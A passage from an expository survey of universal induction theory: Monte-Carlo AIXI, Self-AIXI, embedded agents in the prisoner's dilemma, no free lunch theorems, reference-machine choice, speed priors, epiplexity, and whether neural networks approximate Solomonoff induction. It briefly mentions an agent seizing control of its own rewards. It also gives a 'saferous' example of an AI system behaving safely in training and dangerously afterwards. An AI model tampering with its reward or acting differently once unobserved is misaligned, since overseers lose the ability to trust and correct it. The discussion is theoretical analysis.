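Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI can't run on any computer, and its planning would be impractical even with a simple model of the world. With 4 actions, 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, and a horizon of 10 cycles, it would have 64¹⁰ possible futures to consider, more than a billion billion.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced AIXI's planning and learning with approximations that a computer can run. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, mostly the promising ones. For learning, they adapted a compression method called context tree weighting, which combines predictions from many models, each based on a limited stretch of recent history. They reported encouraging results on a variety of tasks with chance and hidden information.

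Unlike AIXI, the agent is not universal. Veness and colleagues can rely on the mixture bound only if some model in the mixture fits the environment well, and none does when the relevant information lies further back in the history than any of the models use. Their agent shows that AIXI can guide the design of a working program, but it is weak evidence that successful learners in general approximate AIXI, because they built it to imitate AIXI.

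*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) changes the planning in a different way. AIXI's search grows so fast because it takes a maximum at every future decision. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a second mixture of policies, each weighted by how well it has predicted the agent's own actions so far. To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as the second mixture predicts. It takes a maximum only over the present action. A chess player does something similar when she compares a few moves and assumes she will play the rest of the game as she usually does.

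Habits can be bad, so the estimates may start out poor. But when the agent takes an action better than its habitual one, that action joins the record it uses to predict itself, and later estimates assume it will act better. Catt and colleagues claimed a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and reaches the maximum Legg–Hutter score. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that people arguably plan like this too, since we plan without knowing what strategy we will end up following.

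Kim and Lee report that the proof relied on unjustified assumptions, a flaw they credit Cole Wyeth with finding. They repair the proof by having Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. In the long run, the modified agent's future reward comes within a chosen margin of the best achievable, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random. The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's mixtures must contain the true environment and the agent's own policy. It compares the agent's future reward only with the best still achievable from its current situation. On the machine with the dangerous right lever, an agent that acts at random will eventually pull that lever. If doing so ends all payments, the agent still counts as optimal, because no policy could earn more from then on.

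Kim and Lee also designed an agent that doesn't model the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and meets the same long-run standard. Since agents with and without an explicit model of the world can both come close to the best achievable reward, doing so doesn't require learners to converge on the same internal representations.

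### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment but is not part of it. Real agents run on hardware that the world can damage, and other agents can study and predict them. They might also tamper with the source of their rewards. Legg and Hutter granted that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, and they avoided the problem by making the reward part of the environment. AIXI's mixture contains only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so it can't represent itself correctly. For the same reason, two AIXIs that met would each lack a correct hypothesis about the other.

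Hutter had noticed some of this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he mentioned the option of assigning probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its observations, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he asked whether AIXI has a model of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, develops the idea into a theory. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's actions then become evidence about the world, and in particular about agents like itself.

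The effect shows up when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and the agent thinks it will match its choice with probability p, the agent expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7.

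Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior in favour of simple universes supports this kind of reasoning. A program that contains two copies of an agent is barely longer than a program that contains one, so universes with similar agents have relatively high weights. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to let agents have correct hypotheses about each other. This hypothetical device answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it, and avoids contradictions by answering at random in some cases.

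With the oracle, the agents' predictions of each other become consistent, and each agent's policy approaches the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody has tried, so the prior matters here as much as it does for AIXI. Philosophers who judge actions only by what they cause will object that one twin's choice has no effect on the other's, and that defecting earns more whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent which is part of the world should use all the evidence its own choice gives about similar agents. The two sides would therefore disagree about which agent is ideal even if they agreed on the prior and the rewards.

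## No free lunch theorems and the choice of a starting bias

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI both start with a preference for short programs. Every learner needs some starting preference to do better than chance on cases it hasn't seen. The no free lunch theorems establish this. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, credit the best-known version to papers by Cullen Schaffer in 1994 and David Wolpert in 1996. If every possible way of sorting a set of things into two classes is equally likely, every learner gets 50 percent of the unseen examples right on average, so a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

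Wolpert and William Macready published a matching result for search in 1997. Suppose a player opens closed boxes, each containing an unknown sum of money, to find the largest sum in as few tries as possible. If every way of filling the boxes is equally likely, no strategy for choosing the next box beats any other, even if it takes account of what was in the earlier boxes. Both theorems leave out repeats. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that a learner would otherwise get credit for reproducing its training examples, and a search method for going back to a good point it had already found.

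### A proof by counting

Suppose a function gives each of n inputs one of k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any one unseen input, each possible output occurs in k^(n−m−1) of these functions. The learner sees the same data under all the functions that fit, so it has to make the same guess for that input, and the guess is right for exactly 1/k of them.

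Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these values, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each of the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess 0, because f(x) = x is the obvious rule. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it gives f(0) = 9.

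Counting the members of a family of formulas can show that a good fit may be luck, but it can't settle which small family to use. A statistician might object to the cubic rule because it comes from a family of 130,321 cubic formulas, enough for some to fit three points by luck, while there are only 361 straight lines. But the cubic rule also belongs to a family of 361, the formulas x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it around the answer. Still, if the cubic rule is true, the contrived family will predict well and the straight lines will predict badly.

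Testing on fresh data doesn't help either. We could randomly pick a function that fits the three observations, check it on two more inputs, and repeat until one passes. This would take 361 tries on average, and the function that passed would still have only a 1 in 19 chance of predicting the next output correctly.

### Learning the bias from experience

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of straight lines does not justify expecting them over contrived cubics, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem and the same proof covers it. Each problem becomes one input, and the whole function that solves it becomes the output. There are 19¹⁹ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, so 19¹⁹ replaces k in the proof. Even if the last thousand problems all had the solution f(x) = x, every possible function is the next solution in equally many of the problem sequences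 that fit this record.

They apply the same argument to evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 survivors will handle a new input correctly on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first. Selection on past inputs hasn't made the survivors any better at new ones.

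Life on Earth presumably started with a helpful bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules in the primordial soup fell into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones, so functions that a small circuit can compute would have been common from the beginning. Evolution could then build on that bias. The bias came from chemistry, and the counting argument does not guarantee that it will suit future problems.

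### Real problems share structure

Goldblum and colleagues dispute the premise that all problems are equally likely. Under that premise, almost all problems have no pattern. At most one in 512 strings of n binary digits can be produced by a program at least 10 digits shorter than the string. They use this fact to prove their own no free lunch theorem. When labels are random, a classifier can beat guessing only to the extent that its program stores the labels. A classifier with a million-bit program can therefore shorten the encoding of a billion random yes-or-no labels by at most about a million bits, or a thousandth of a bit per label.

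Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections and of various tables of data. In most cases the compressed network, its code and the corrections for its errors took far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels. They also turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small image, with one pixel per column, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well on new rows, even though the tables have none of the spatial layout of a photograph. This is good evidence that real problems share structure, and that a bias built for one kind of data can be useful for another.

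They also dispute the idea that an expert has to choose a learner by hand for every problem. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples kept out of training and keeps the best one. There is more than a 99 percent chance that its error rate on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. So it is safe to automate the choice. But this guarantees only that the two error rates will be close, not that either will be low. On patternless data, even the best of the 100 million models would have an error rate close to 50 percent on both the 20,000 examples and the new data.

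Some no free lunch theorems don't assume that all problems are equally likely. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) considers a learner that predicts each digit of an infinite binary sequence from the digits before it, and succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the learner's predictions match the rest of the sequence, so each finite opening leads to at most one sequence on which it makes no further mistakes. The sequences on which it succeeds can therefore be put in a numbered list. The set of all binary sequences is too large for any such list, so every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on.

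Even if we only need to learn the sequences some program can produce, Belot shows that for learners that are themselves programs, successes are still extremely rare, in a more technical sense of the word. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that there is no cleverest learning machine. For any machine, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, whichever of 0 and 1 the machine rates as less likely to come next (or either, if it rates them equally). The machine never learns this sequence, though a program can generate it. We can then build a second machine that learns this sequence and everything the first one could, but the same method produces a sequence that the second machine never learns. Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable sequence only because it isn't a program that anyone could run.

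Even if simple problems are more common, a preference for simplicity may not help much. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) studies search with problems weighted as in Solomonoff's theory. Suppose one box in a row of a million contains a prize. "The first box" is a short description, while some other box takes about 19 bits to describe. The prize is more likely to be in the first box, so opening that one before the other finds the prize sooner on average. The no free lunch result therefore fails for every large enough search space, but the advantage can be small. How large the space has to be depends on the reference machine.

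### Simple in which language?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the evidence that real data are simple, but they ask which language the data are simple in. Every set of probabilities has a matching code, so every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. They illustrate this with a variant of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose developers train an AI system to give safe answers, and "saferous" means safe during training and dangerous afterwards. Every safe answer in training is also saferous, so the training examples fit the rules "be safe" and "be saferous" equally well. "Be safe" is the shorter rule in English, but it would be the longer one in a language that had a word for saferous and none for safe.

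The standard defence is the invariance theorem. For any two reference machines A and B, there is a constant c such that

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c for every object x

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities measured on the two machines. To prove it, take the shortest program for x on B and put an interpreter in front of it, meaning a program that makes A behave like B. The result is a program for x on A, and the interpreter has the same length c whatever x is. The same argument works in the other direction. The two measures therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

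Sterkenburg's critical chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains why this is weaker than it sounds. The difference per symbol shrinks towards zero if we fix the two machines and let the data grow, but it can be as large as we like if we fix the data first and then choose the machines.

In the example with 19 inputs, let g be any function that fits the three observations and has g(0) = 13. Suppose a machine B prints the table of g if its program starts with a 1, and otherwise drops the first digit and runs the rest on the ordinary machine A. B can still run every program that A can, but each needs one extra digit. If f(x) = x takes 10 digits on A, it takes 11 on B, where g takes only one, so the odds favour g by about a thousand to one. A predictor based on B will therefore predict that f(0) is 13.

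A full table of 19 values takes only about 81 bits, so B has a short description. The interpreter that makes A imitate B needs roughly that many bits plus a few instructions, and the invariance theorem allows far larger constants. Observing f(0) = 0 next would rule out g, but we could have built B around a function that goes wrong later. For any finite set of data, there is a machine whose predictor fits all of it and then confidently predicts nonsense. Leike and Hutter used the same freedom to choose the machine to make AIXI follow almost any policy.

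Enough data will eventually make up for a bad choice of machine. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) confirms that, with unlimited time, Solomonoff induction succeeds once the data are sufficiently longer than the program that generates them. But the program's length also depends on the machine, so no one can use the theorem to determine whether they have enough data.

### Counting what the learner can already reach

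Ebtekar and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in September 2026. One of them, Hutter, founded AIXI theory, so their claims about what the result means need an independent check, though the proof is only a few lines long and easy to verify.

They measure simplicity relative to the learner instead of looking for an absolute standard. The measure is the length of the instruction the learner needs to obtain a predictor, given everything it can already access, which they call its information vantage point. For example, you could give someone the text of *Hamlet* by copying it out in full, but a web address is enough if they have an internet connection, and the title is enough if they know the play by heart. Similarly, an AI program with internet access can reach an enormous library of code with one short command.

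In the formal version, the reference machine can consult a store q of background information, and M^q is Solomonoff's predictor on this machine. Under the older bound, Solomonoff's predictor could lose up to 8 million bits more than a one-megabyte forecasting program. If q contains that program, a command of a few hundred bits might be enough to fetch it, and the bound would then fall to about a few hundred bits. q can also contain programming languages, so a learner with access to several doesn't have to commit to one. Nobody's store of background information contains the odd machine B, and describing it would take about as many bits as describing g.

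Their main theorem also covers rivals that aren't in q. Let p be the rival's code and x the data. Then

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

where I(p : x) is the number of bits M^q would save on x if it could consult p as well as q. The rival can win only by as much as its code already reveals about the data.

The proof uses a third predictor that has access to both p and q. Its mixture contains a program that runs the rival's code, and this program has the same short length for every rival. By the mixture bound, the third predictor loses at most a constant more than the rival. M^q loses I(p : x) more than the third predictor, by the definition of I(p : x). Adding the two differences gives the theorem.

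A rival with next season's football results written into its code can win by a wide margin, and I(p : x) is then large. Adding a billion random digits unrelated to the data would not raise the margin this bound allows, although the older bound would have allowed a billion bits for their length. In the example with 19 inputs, we can easily write a predictor that settles on f(x) = x after seeing f(4) = 4. For a predictor to settle on the cubic that early, its code would need to contain about as much information as the other two observations.

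A further theorem limits how much information about the data an engineer can expect to build into a rival. If a 500-bit program generates the rival, using q and any number of random bits, the rival's expected information about the data is at most 500 bits plus a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that engineers, like all physical processes, do nothing a computer couldn't do in principle. On that assumption, nobody who starts from the same vantage point can expect to design a rival that does much better than M^q.

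### What the guarantee is worth

Ebtekar and colleagues list Simon McGregor (2014), Daniel Herrmann (2020), Neth and Sterkenburg among those who have challenged the idea that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard". Sterkenburg's chapter doesn't address the new theorem, which appeared six months later, but several of his arguments are relevant to it.

He compares this type of defence with one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work but hoped to show that it works whenever any method does. The defence based on the new theorem has the same form, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that M^q may predict badly. A patient who knows that no available treatment is better than the one on offer has a good reason to take it, but no reason yet to expect a cure. Similarly, if anyone could run M^q, the theorem could justify choosing it over its rivals,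 but to justify expecting the sun to rise tomorrow we would still need to assume that the world suits our bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem assumes less about the world than Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate, but thinks it plausible that the methods people can develop are computable. Ebtekar and colleagues need to assume only that these methods are computable, which is an improvement.

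The starting bias remains, however, in what the store q contains and how it is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library that holds every possible book. Directions to a particular book would be as long as the book, so access to the library would be worthless unless the librarians had made a book like *Hamlet* easy to find by putting it on an altar. A learner whose store made different items easy to find would have a different prior, and the theorem would hold for it too. It would even hold for a learner whose basic machine was B. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on one simple basic machine, perhaps one that is easy to build from physical parts. That is sensible, but it is a separate argument for a particular bias, and Sterkenburg says any defence of one machine must ultimately rest on such an argument.

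The guarantee also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. Suppose the learner has to name the next digit, and we count its mistakes. An adversary who always supplies the digit to which M^q assigns the lower probability will make the learner wrong every time. On the same sequence, at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" will be right at least half the time, though both contain negligible information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences occur naturally, since generating one requires calculating M^q, which no program can do. But they only conjecture how to extend the bound, and many real decisions require a definite choice.

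The most serious difficulty is that M^q is not itself accessible, so the theorem compares methods people could use with one they couldn't. Putnam's argument still applies to the methods a computer can run, and each of them can fall behind some rival without limit. An approximation to M^q that stops after a fixed time is one of those methods, so it loses the guarantee. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of machine and time limit. Advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

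Neth makes the same point with a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. Defenders of Solomonoff induction often say that the choice of machine doesn't matter because different versions agree in the long run, and that it doesn't matter that the ideal is uncomputable because we can approximate it. They can't rely on both claims, because two approximations need not agree even in the long run. Ebtekar and colleagues can avoid the first claim, since they tie the choice of machine to what the learner can reach, but they still have to explain which of the ideal's properties an approximation keeps.

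The theorem assumes unlimited computing power, but it still sets a limit on what anyone could achieve from a given vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate a use for this limit with image classifiers that recognise water birds by the water behind them. If M^q avoided this mistake, a better algorithm could avoid it too, but if M^q also made it, the problem would lie in the training data. The distinction is useful, but nobody can run M^q to find out which is true.

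The limit also doesn't show how close a practical learner could come to it. "Accessible" here includes everything that a short program could find with unlimited time, such as the key to a cipher that would take billions of years to break. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computing power, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Their analysis doesn't cover the trade-off between learning from less data and using less computing time.

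## What limited computing power leaves of the optimum

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and Ebtekar and colleagues defend it only as the optimum for unlimited computing power. Their claim would be more useful to engineers if there were also a best learner among those a computer can run.

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly, because of the halting problem. M(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x, so to compute it we would have to know which programs ever print x. Some run for a very long time without printing anything, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which of those will eventually finish. If we run more programs for longer, our estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but we never know how much is missing. A forecast is the ratio of two such sums, so an estimate of it can be too high or too low.

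Putnam's diagonal argument of 1963 gives a second proof that no program can calculate M's forecasts. For any program that predicts binary digits, there is a computable sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. If the program predicts whichever digit has appeared more often so far, and 0 when there is a tie, that sequence is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. If a program could calculate M's forecasts, the sequence built this way against M would also be computable. M would then have to learn to predict it, by Solomonoff's convergence theorem, and also get every digit wrong, which is a contradiction.

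### Strong predictors are complicated

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author on the Legg–Hutter score, asks how much of Solomonoff's theory a program could keep. He says that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Under this definition, some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros.

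But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by a program that runs the predictor and reverses its guesses. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence whose program is little more than 500 bits long. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be roughly n bits or longer itself. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor is less likely to guess.

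Legg also proves that past a certain point nobody can verify such a predictor. A program could search all possible proofs from some set of axioms for one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits. This program would be short, since the number one million takes only about 20 binary digits to write. If it found a proof, it would print the predictor, which would make the program a short description of a predictor that has no short description. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though such predictors do. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine.

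This counts against the hope of writing down a short formula for intelligence and then running it. Solomonoff's formula fits on one line, but it defines ideal prediction without giving a procedure for computing it. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

Two points make this result less discouraging. First, the sequences that force predictors to be complicated take an enormous number of steps to compute. If some program prints the first n digits of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n, then one short predictor learns that sequence. It runs every program of up to n digits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one that fits the data. After 100 digits, however, a single forecast takes about 10⁶⁰ steps. Second, Legg's theorem applies to the finished predictor, including anything it learned beforehand. A short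 learning algorithm can produce a complicated predictor if it trains on enough varied data, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor will be good.

### Levin search

In 1973 Levin described a way to solve problems almost as fast as the best program for them, without knowing that program. It works when answers are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of L bits a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time. If no program is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most 1, as they do for codewords. An L-bit program that needs t steps therefore finishes by the time the whole search has taken 2ᴸ × t steps.

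| Length of the program | Search time as a multiple of its running time | Search time if the program takes one second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

The last figure is about three trillion times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters. Levin search is still optimal in a formal sense, because the multiple depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. *The New AI* also describes a later method by Hutter for problems whose answers are hard to check. This method searches for programs together with proofs that they are correct and fast. The paper notes that a constant added to the running time is generally better than one that multiplies it, but that either can make a search useless in practice.

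### Priors that penalize slow programs

Solomonoff's prior treats a program that takes a trillion years like one of the same length that takes a second. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" in 2002 to change this. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his version and a simpler one of their own:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / (running time of p) over all programs p that print x

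Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps therefore has about the same weight as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand.

Filan and colleagues' prior predicts well if the source of the data is quick to compute. A program must be able to calculate the source's probabilities, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. The expected regret then grows at most with the logarithm of that length, and so does the number of mistakes if the source is deterministic. Schmidhuber's prior in effect counts a program's length twice. Filan and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for it when the source is deterministic, but leave the case of random sources open.

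Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, though only in theory. The paper's methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the other. For comparison, 2²⁰ is about a million, while 2 to the power of 2²⁰ has more than 300,000 digits.

No cleverer method could bring either down to polynomial time, because the diagonal argument applies again. If a program could calculate the prior in polynomial time, it could also produce, in polynomial time, the sequence on which the prior gets every digit wrong. The prior would then have to learn that sequence too, which is a contradiction. In general, a predictor that learns everything programs can produce within some broad limit must exceed that limit itself.

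One response is to restrict which sources the predictor has to learn. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, who fixed in advance how complicated and how slow the sources could be. He proved that a single polynomial-time predictor can learn all the sources within those limits. But someone has to choose the limits, and the guarantee doesn't cover sources even slightly outside them.

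### The best learning rate, eventually

Another way out is to ask only how fast errors shrink once there are enough data. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, describes a learner that is optimal in this sense. Given n labelled examples and a time limit, it does the following:

1. It lists the first log n programs in alphabetical order.
2. It trains each one on 99 percent of the examples and stops any that reach the time limit.
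3. It tests the results on the remaining 1 percent and keeps the best.

Suppose a rival learner that stays within the time limit has an error rate that falls as n^(−α), with α below 1/2. For large enough n, the universal learner's error rate falls with the same exponent and is at most about 1 percent higher than the rival's. Its total running time exceeds the limit only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The rival could be a program that contains all the parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or any method for ordinary computers not yet invented.

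"Large enough" can mean far more examples than anyone could collect, because the learner doesn't try the k-th program on its list until n, the number of examples, is exponential in k. With a billion examples and logarithms to base 2, it tries 30 programs, which are all the strings of one to four binary digits. The thousandth program has only nine digits, but the learner needs about 10³⁰¹ examples to reach it. Trying a billion programs instead of 30 would multiply the running time by about 33 million and still reach only programs of about 29 digits, while a program containing GPT-3's parameters has trillions of digits.

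This guarantee doesn't contradict the no free lunch theorems, because it applies to a fixed problem and a fixed rival as the number of examples grows. For any given number of examples, there can still be a problem on which the learner does badly.

Nakkiran calls the algorithm a theoretical curiosity and asks how else we should measure progress if the best possible rate is so easy to get. The question also matters for the regularity claim, because a learner can have the best possible exponent and still be useless on any amount of data that will ever exist. A good exponent alone therefore isn't evidence that a system is close to an optimum.

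### What a limited learner can find in data

These results concern how closely a limited learner can match Solomonoff's standard. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a standard that depends on the learner's computing power, so the same string can be almost entirely predictable for one learner and almost entirely random for another. One of its examples is a cryptographic generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. If the generator is secure, as cryptographers believe some are, no polynomial-time predictor without the seed can do noticeably better than guessing, so even the best one would lose about a million bits.

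They define epiplexity using the two-part messages of the minimum description length principle. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss on the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner with this time limit can find. The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that learner. The output of the secure generator has very low epiplexity and nearly the highest possible entropy. A repeating pattern has low epiplexity and low entropy.

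Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and his co-authors train neural networks instead. Their rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token (a word fragment that a language model reads) to 4 over a million tokens, the estimate is 3 million bits. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, usually gives a figure several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

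With equal computing power, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and least in small photographs, where more than 99 percent of the information looked random to the network. They suggest this helps explain why training on text helps with so many other tasks. In another experiment, they trained networks on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Putting the final position first made the games harder to predict but raised their epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from this order were better at judging which side had the better position, but no better at chess puzzles. The evidence is suggestive but limited, and Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task.

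Their most interesting result for the optimum claim comes from a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Networks had to predict the row many steps later. With little computing power, the best network learned a growing collection of rules of thumb about moving patterns and their collisions, and epiplexity rose. Above a certain amount of computing power, the best network worked through the steps one at a time, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because that network had learned the short rule that produces each row from the one before.

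A limited learner's best program can be longer than an unlimited learner's and work on different principles, which is a problem for the idea that learners steadily approach one solution as they grow. Finzi and colleagues think it is uncommon for more computing power to make a learner switch to a shorter program. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure at any realistic scale, because the short program might be a simulation of physics that nobody could ever run.

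### Learning as a way to save time

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue that when answers can be checked, a system with unlimited computing power does not need to learn. It could prove any provable theorem by trying every possible proof, without knowing any mathematics. They call such systems savants, and worry that benchmark scores could keep rising with scale while the systems rely less and less on insight.

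In their view, the benefit of learning is speed. Levin search takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as running the 100-bit program it is looking for. But if past experience supplies 80 of those bits, only 20 are left to search for, and the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about a million. In general, each bit of information that the training data share with the solution halves the search time, so 10 shared bits make the search about 1,000 times faster.

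The total saving can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the problems. If that process were Solomonoff's prior, which has a very short definition, past problems would give almost no help with new ones. Achille and Soatto therefore assume that real data contain an endless supply of facts, most of them rare. From this they derive a formula for how much training data a system needs, which gives about 100,000 tokens for solutions 10,000 tokens long. They admit that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch, so the formula is not yet a quantitative law.

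The worry about savants concerns a distant limit. Blind search for even a 100-bit program is hopeless, so a system that solves hard problems today must get most of its speed from what it has learned or what its builders put in. Brute force also doesn't obviously mean less insight. In the cellular automaton example, the network that worked through every step had probably found the true rule, while the others had only useful approximations.

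Achille and Soatto propose judging systems by success per unit of time or computing power instead of accuracy alone. This would expose a savant, but it wouldn't produce a single ranking. Suppose one system solves 90 percent of problems and takes an hour on each, while another solves 60 percent and takes a minute. The second solves 40 times as many problems per hour, but someone who needs the answer to one problem by tomorrow should choose the first. Achille and Soatto accept that the right balance depends on the task and the user, so a single score would require somebody to decide how much time matters relative to accuracy.

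## Whether neural networks approximate universal induction

Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of parameters a little at a time, without searching through programs or measuring their length. Even so, Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If they are right, the optimum claim describes real machines as well as an ideal one. But much of the evidence concerns simplicity in a looser sense than program length, and critics have begun to test language models directly against the ideal.

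### What a network can represent

People often explain the success of neural networks with the universal approximation theorems. George Cybenko proved one in 1989 for networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the a's, w's and b's are the parameters, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Cybenko showed that for any continuous function and any margin of error, some network of this form stays within that margin of the function for every input. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that many curves without the S-shape also work.

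The case of one input shows why. If w is very large, σ(wx + b) jumps from 0 to 1 almost at a single point, so 100 such units add up to a staircase with 100 steps. If the target never has a slope steeper than 1, a staircase with steps 1/100 wide can stay within about 0.005 of it.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of units and shows only that suitable parameters exist. A lookup table offers the same guarantee. It can divide each input dimension into ten intervals and store one value for every combination, with finer intervals if the result is too coarse. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, ten intervals per pixel already give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, while the visible universe has perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms, which are tables of this kind, are universal approximators too, and they consider it misleading to cite the theorem as the reason networks work.

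A standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of that size, which would fill at most 60,000 cells and leave the rest of the table empty. A useful learner also has to find good parameters in a reasonable time and predict well on inputs it hasn't seen.

Finding parameters that fit the data can be very hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that fitting a network of only three units belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In practice, however, fitting is usually easy. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) notes that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, routinely brings training error close to zero.

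The main question is why neural networks predict well on new inputs, and universality makes it harder to answer. A network that can represent any function can represent all the functions that fit the training data but predict badly elsewhere. In the puzzle with 19 inputs, it could represent both the straight line and the contrived cubic.

### What a network can compute

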